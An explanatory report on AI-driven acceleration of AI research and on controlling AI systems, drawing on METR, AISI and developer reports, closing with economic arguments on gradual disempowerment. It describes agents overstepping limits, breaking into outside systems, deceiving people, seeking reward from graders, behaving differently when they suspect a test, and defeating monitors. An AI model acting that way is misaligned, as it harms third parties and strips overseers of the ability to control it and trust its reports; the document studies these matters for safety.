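A fizzle could also be dangerous. At *r* = 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to a year of progress in the best AI systems at the time of their paper, but here the progress would start from systems that could already replace the researchers who built them.

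### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If accumulated research doubled about every 13 months then, *r* would be 13/9, or about 1.4. Eth and Davidson collect estimates like this, mostly from the research group Epoch AI.

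| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

All but one of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentiles run from 0.8 to 2.4, a range that includes both fizzles and explosions. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, which ignores changes in their skill and equipment. The estimate for algorithms in general is even cruder. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

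Eth and Davidson's best guess for today's AI is that *r* is between 1 and 4. They reach this range partly by adjusting the historical figures upwards. Improvements made after the main training, such as better tools for the model to use, might double *r*, and new abilities that do not show up as efficiency gains might double it again. Both adjustments are plausible, but they are judgements, and together they would raise the figure for chess from 0.8 to 3.2. The claim that *r* is well above 1 therefore depends on these adjustments at least as much as on the data.

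### What could slow the feedback down

The most serious objection is that a shortage of computing power for testing ideas could slow progress. The historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but there were only enough chips to run as many tests as before, most of the ideas would have to wait.

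Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and work on methods that need no large experiments. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that as the best models grow, experiments on small ones may become less informative, which would offset some of this reduction in computing power.

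In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis, labour could substitute for computing power. In the other, which accounted for useful experiments growing with the leading models, adding more of either helped little without more of the other. An intelligence explosion without more chips is possible under the first result but very hard under the second. They did not have enough data to tell which version was right.

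Long training runs also limit how fast AI can improve. If training a new model takes three months, a company can train at most four generations in a row each year, however clever its researchers are. Better algorithms could shorten the runs, but companies have usually used such gains to train larger models instead. To release new generations faster, they would have to accept a smaller improvement from each one. They could also improve a model after training, which takes less time.

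The simple model also assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one working for ten months. In practice, the ten duplicate work and wait for each other's results. Allowing for this moves every case closer to steady exponential growth, so explosions accelerate less and fizzles slow down less. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this effect in a later model, along with the distance to the limits of what software can do.

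Those limits must exist, since a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. Nobody knows how far away they are. Eth and Davidson estimate that the human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. Developers could therefore make training about 100 times more efficient just by matching the brain. That is between six and seven doublings, which would take about five months at *r* = 1.2. The estimate for the brain could be badly wrong, but it gives little reason to expect software to reach its limits as soon as AI can match human researchers.

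### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports how much of the company's research and engineering AI already does. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

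A team can also produce much more code without doing much more research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, analyzed what the eightfold figure implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every hour of coding requires an hour of other work, then instant coding could at most double what they achieve. If their code output rose eightfold, they must have found ways to use more code per idea, or some of the extra code must be worth less. One reader of his analysis described a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

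Anthropic asked 130 research staff in March how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

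Tests with fixed goals are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they do not mean that Anthropic could train its real models 52 times faster. But the test was the same each time, and the improvement over one year is very large.

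AI has also done well on some open-ended research. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem that matters for scalable oversight. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

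Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. Anthropic found 129 points in real work sessions where a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher did 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier scored 51%. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude could often help a researcher who was about to make a mistake, but it would also have made many mistakes itself.

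Anthropic argues that this may not hold progress back much, because most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still did the other 10% at their old speed, the job would go only ten times faster. Human code review has already become one of these slow parts at Anthropic. That is a problem for control, because a company that wants to move faster has a reason to review less.

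In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the work AI leads, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). His projection assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first, but the results on judgement give some reason to doubt this.

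### METR's estimate of the speed-up

These figures show how much AI contributes to research, but not whether models are improving faster as a result. METR tried to measure that directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

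The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

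METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies started training models to reason at length. METR's comparison period begins just before that change, so METR measured the current speed-up against a pace that was already fast.

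The acceleration surprised many observers. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. The acceleration is harder to see from outside Anthropic, because the public models alone are consistent with one large jump followed by progress at the old rate. It becomes clearer only when the company's unreleased models are included.

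Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in a fuller, unpublished version of that report was a speedup just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future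 models.

### What a doubling implies about the researchers

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

A model's ability depends on both its software and the computing power used to train it. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power still adds only one, software has to add three, so software research must go three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour:

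labour needed = 3² = 9 times as much.

Cotra allows for a range of four to nine at the start of a speed-up. After several months, researchers have found the easier ideas, so she puts the figure today at roughly ten, with a lot of uncertainty. That is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. She compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Anyone overseeing them from outside is in much the same position as Aguirre's slow chief executive.

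Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double progress. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take about ten times the effect it was then observing, or about a 40-fold increase in productivity if staff were right that they produced four times as much. The disagreement is mostly about how much experiments limit research, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

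Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling in speed does not show that *r* is above 1, because a very good new tool can double the speed of research once and then have no further effect. Also, AI does all the research in Eth and Davidson's model, while METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Stronger evidence of a feedback loop would be a speed-up that kept growing even though computing power grew no faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

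### What these measurements leave out

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders so have to trust METR's judgement on the main points, including how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

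A company that wants investors has a reason to make its AI look powerful. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June account. But on the most important number, Anthropic's public statement in August was more cautious than its private one.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks whose answers a test can check, and much real work is not like that. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. According to its summary, none met the standard it expects of employees. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast on tests while their reliability at real work improves more slowly. Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI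 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The pace of AI progress matters for control mainly in comparison with the pace of safety work, which METR's figure doesn't cover. If AI doubled the pace of both, developers would have half as long to study each new system but could learn twice as much per month. AI may speed up some safety research, as the Claude agents' work on supervision suggests. Investigating real incidents, agreeing on standards and deciding whether to trust results depend more on people, so they will speed up less. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which would have given some indication of the balance between the two. Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR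 had reached a conclusion.

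## What present AI systems show about control

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, so the evidence about control comes from weaker systems. If today's agents can't escape from their developers because they lack the skill, more skilled agents may still be able to. How training shapes the behaviour of today's agents is more informative, because developers will probably train their successors in similar ways. Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour, because an AI with good aims has little reason to misbehave, while one with bad aims may behave well to pass.

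There is fairly good evidence that people can stop present AI systems. However, the most capable agents do not reliably follow instructions on hard tasks, and nobody has shown that the methods developers use on present systems will also work on much stronger ones.

### Whether people can stop them

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they use internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

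In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a government order, which also shows that a company can switch off a commercial product when it wants to. So present systems can be stopped, but METR expected this to become less certain within months.

One reason for METR's confidence was that the best models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI, and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

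The protection has since become weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. AISI's previous best result was about six minutes. An attack that needed days of planning would probably still leave traces in the model's written reasoning, but a simpler one might not.

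People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it, and they can be slow to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the fourth, which dated from January and was not found until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had picked out and found no other case as serious, which is reassuring if Claude can reliably judge the behaviour of Claude models.

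### Two readings of the July incident

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents taking an internal test worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

People who regard this as a correctable lapse can point to the conditions of the test. ABC News reports that some observers noted people had disabled some of the guardrails. OpenAI has also said that its teams saw agents taking unexpected actions as early as May, so a quicker response might have prevented the breach. Anthropic offered a similar defense for its own four incidents. Its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company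 later walked the letter back.

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the OpenAI incident with Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, puts more weight on the agents' motives. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls concentrating on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Amodei also thinks it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure. Meta reported a similar case in August.

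An incident at AISI helps to separate these readings, because AISI had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access. The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is far higher than four cases in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so in them the model had no opportunity to do the same.

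*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why this happened. Mythos 5 often concluded, without good reason, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Neither an honest mistake about the setting nor one company's carelessness can therefore fully explain the behaviour.

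Better test environments would prevent many incidents, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. But restricting access removes the opportunity for an incident without changing how the agent would behave online. Customers want agents that can work on the open internet, so developers cannot rely on keeping them offline.

In the spring, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. These findings only partly fit Omohundro's argument. The agents treated rules as obstacles to the immediate task, as he would predict, but they did not go on to collect resources for later.

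The July investigation also showed how hard it is for people to reconstruct what a large group of agents has done. The three investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files. If each had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about nine seconds per item, and no time for the 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

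### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Cotra was surprised by how much the agents in the July incident thought about the system that would score them. They kept working on that system even after they had found the answers to the test. One possible explanation is *reward-seeking*, in which a model aims for whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the program or AI that scores the model's attempts during training.

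Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what users want. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers a compact style of computer code, and it begins to write in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like compact code too. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these explanations by making the grader and the user want different things:

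1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training.
2. They trained each version further on invented documents, so that it came to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another.
3. They observed which of the two the model followed.

Later versions sided more with the grader, so in that run more training made the model less inclined to do what people wanted when that conflicted with the grader. The result comes from one run of a model that is now well behind the best, and developers normally add safety training, which might weaken the effect. But it is direct evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended goals, a claim Yudkowsky and Soares support mainly with an analogy to evolution.

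Developers would have some control over a reward-seeking AI because they decide what to reward. It would have no ambitions beyond a high score, and would accept shutdown if the grader rewarded that. But they could lose that control when the AI can raise its score more easily by interfering with the grader than by doing the work. It may also behave differently when it believes that nobody is grading it, which is hard to test for because the tests are themselves a kind of grading.

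### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, stayed within its limits much more often than Mythos 5 in one test. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what an agent can reach. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026).

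But Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is being tested. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). The effect on the results depends on how the model behaves when it is suspicious and on whether it is equally suspicious in ordinary use. The four models in this table are invented, and each suspects 96% of tests.

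| How the model behaves | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time, whatever it suspects | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehaves 25% of the time, but never when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use | 1% | 25% |
| The same, but suspects a test in 96% of real use too | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehaves 20% of the time when it suspects a test and never otherwise, and never suspects one in real use | 19% | 0% |

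The first three models get the same test result, but the second is far more dangerous. The third model's suspicion does no harm because it can't tell tests from real use, so it behaves well almost everywhere. A developer could try to exploit this by making tests and ordinary work look alike.

The fourth model looks worse in tests than it is, because it does things in a supposed simulation that it would not do in reality. Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated, but those targets were real people in the original incident. Its judgement about what was real could not be trusted, which weakens any defence of it as a model of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model suspected a simulation.

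Newer models misbehaved less than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic repeated the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they realised they were being tested.

When Anthropic audits a model, it reads the model's internal activity and scores how strongly suspicion of a test affects what the model does. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, suspicion affected a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An increase of that size looks too small to explain a fall in sandbox violations from 39% to about 3%. Opus 5.5 also did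 almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, even though suspicion affected its choices less often in the audits. Training therefore probably explains part of the fall, though the audits and the sandbox tests used different scenarios, and the audits may miss suspicion that the tools cannot detect.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how often its model suspects a test but barely estimates what this does to the model's behaviour. An experiment could address that by running the same scenarios with the suspicion made stronger or weaker. Højmark and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to use their method of instilling beliefs to study other tendencies that suspicion of a test would normally obscure.

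### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

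This is good evidence that a developer's tests can find serious faults in a very capable model, and that a company will sometimes act on them even at a loss to itself. The stepwise approach to control depends on both. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a new flagship to sell. A successor to the shelved model was also available by November. A company would find it much harder to hold a model back for a year while a competitor sold a better one.

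The fault was also closely related to the feature OpenAI wanted to sell. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. An agent that works alone for days has to make many decisions without asking, and developers have to train it to recognise which ones to leave to humans.

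Withholding a model from customers removes only the dangers that come from their use of it, and the model can still be dangerous inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI was still testing internally. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as when customers use them.

Developers can train a model until it passes a test that its predecessor failed. The new model may pass because it has become more honest, or because it has learned to recognize that kind of test. To tell which, developers would need new tests that played no part in training.

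### Whether the methods will scale

Companies' arguments that their present models are safe depend partly on the models' limits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 would help cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably contain lesser problems. It also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

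Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not remove anything.

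Their doubt about detection matters a great deal. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If an assessment catches nine out of ten such models and never fails a safe one, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 1%. If it catches only one in five, the estimate falls only to about 8%.

An argument based on limited capability also weakens with each new model, and evaluators are finding those limits harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices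 in open-ended research.

Oversight methods face a similar problem. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), based on interviews with 25 experts, found that existing methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that developers may not preserve, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to recognise tests. AISI identified more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate, and warned that some losses could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of these properties. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

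These findings are more worrying than the results of Engels and colleagues' oversight games because they come from tests of real frontier models over a few months. They do not show that the decline has to continue. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason entirely inside their internal state will replace those that reason in text. That depends partly on developers, who could decline to build models that reason internally, though they might lose customers to competitors that did.

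The fall in sandbox violations is the best recent evidence for the optimists, since it suggests that developers can correct a serious fault within a few months. They found that fault because Mythos 5 misbehaved openly. The stepwise approach depends on later models also misbehaving openly enough to be caught, but those models will probably be better at recognising tests and will have less need to write down their plans.

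## Whether economic change would take control from people

People could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Companies and governments could hand more and more decisions to AI because people take too long to check them. States and AI owners could also stop needing ordinary people's work, taxes and consent, which would leave most people with little bargaining power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even if AI improves only in small steps. The loss, it argues, could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

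### Decisions that nobody checks

Suppose an AI agent approves refunds, orders stock and sets prices for a chain of shops, making 1,000 decisions an hour. A person who needs five minutes to review each decision can check 12 an hour, or 1.2% of them. Checking all of them would take 84 reviewers, and a rival that didn't employ them could charge less.

Checking a random sample of the agent's decisions can still protect a shop from common mistakes, but it gives little protection against a rare disaster. If one decision in 100 is bad, a reviewer who checks 96 in a working day has a 62% chance of seeing at least one bad one, although the agent will have made about 80 bad decisions by then. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the reviewer's chance falls to about 1%.

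Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into accepting this. An expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but few such costs for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it. This loss of training matters most for control, because it removes the people who would later review the AI's work. A bank that stops hiring junior analysts now will have nobody with ten years' experience to judge its AI's lending a decade later.

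People can delegate without losing control, as Chin and colleagues define it, since nobody needs to approve each stop a lift makes. A shop owner who delegates to an AI agent can replace it if she sees her profits fall. She loses control when she depends on the agent's own reports to judge how well it is doing, or has no staff left who could take over.

### What institutions need people for

Economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they have needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than votes, boycotts and strikes do. They add that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on its people.

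In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned some herself. If AI did all this work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The need for skilled workers gave rulers a reason to build schools, and the need for large armies gave them a reason to extend political rights. An automated police force would not refuse orders the way soldiers did in Moscow in 1991, and it might detect protests before they began. AI could also draft laws so complicated that citizens would need an AI's help to use them.

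Culture depends on people too. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can write and pass on ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies adopted the same character with little prompting. The harm was small, and one chatbot character is weak evidence that culture could come to harm people.

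When people lose control in one area, they can lose it in another. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend the savings on lobbying against limits on AI, and then replace more staff. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

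*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like these for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection has some force, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, hostile governments and attacks on data centres well before people became powerless. But the milder outcome might provoke much less resistance, because most people would be getting richer.

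### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Many countries with valuable natural resources have poor citizens and bad governments, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A ruler who gets enough money from oil has little reason to educate people so that he can tax them. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere a similar incentive to neglect people.

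They think employers will replace staff starting with the most junior. In their example, an AI does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms first hire fewer juniors, then none. Layoffs begin in the next recession and gradually reach managers. Eventually, a few firms have no human employees.

Oil-rich states differ more than the comparison suggests. Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had the same autocratic ruler for decades. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats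 share their wealth when they have reason to fear a revolt.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from an AI-powered state. A ruler who had bought off the public could return to repression, and surveillance and armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They also expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and workers have to pump it.

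They find another precedent in the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry forces, and economic inequality fell. If this account is right, how much power ordinary people have depends heavily on whether they are useful in war.

### Wages when machines can do every task

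In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use an economic model to study what would happen to wages. They divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Over time, machines in the model become able to do harder and harder tasks.

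Wages then depend on a race between automation and investment. Building more machines raises wages, because the tasks that only people can do become the scarce part of production. Automating more tasks eventually lowers wages, because people have to crowd into whatever is left. Labour stops being scarce when

share of tasks that machines can do ≥ *K* / (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the quantity of machines and *L* the quantity of labour, in the same units. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the human-only tasks require. Some of them have to do work that machines can also do, and wages fall to what a machine earns.

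Korinek and Suh's model starts with 4.6 units of machines and 1 unit of labour, and the machines can do 61% of tasks. Without further investment, labour would stop being scarce when machines could do 82% of tasks (4.6/5.6). Wages can therefore collapse while almost a fifth of tasks still require people. If the quantity of machines doubled, the threshold would rise to 90%.

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
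|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Keeps growing | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

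With these starting values, a collapse would leave wages almost two-thirds below their initial level, even as output doubled about every four years. Limited natural resources make workers worse off. When 10% of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest scenario. But if AI also speeds up scientific research, all incomes tend to rise, including wages.

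Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, looks further ahead, assuming that AI can eventually do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls work *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing food and energy, and *supplementary* if it can, such as live performance. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but only because computing power is more valuable elsewhere, so they can never earn more than it would cost to replace them.

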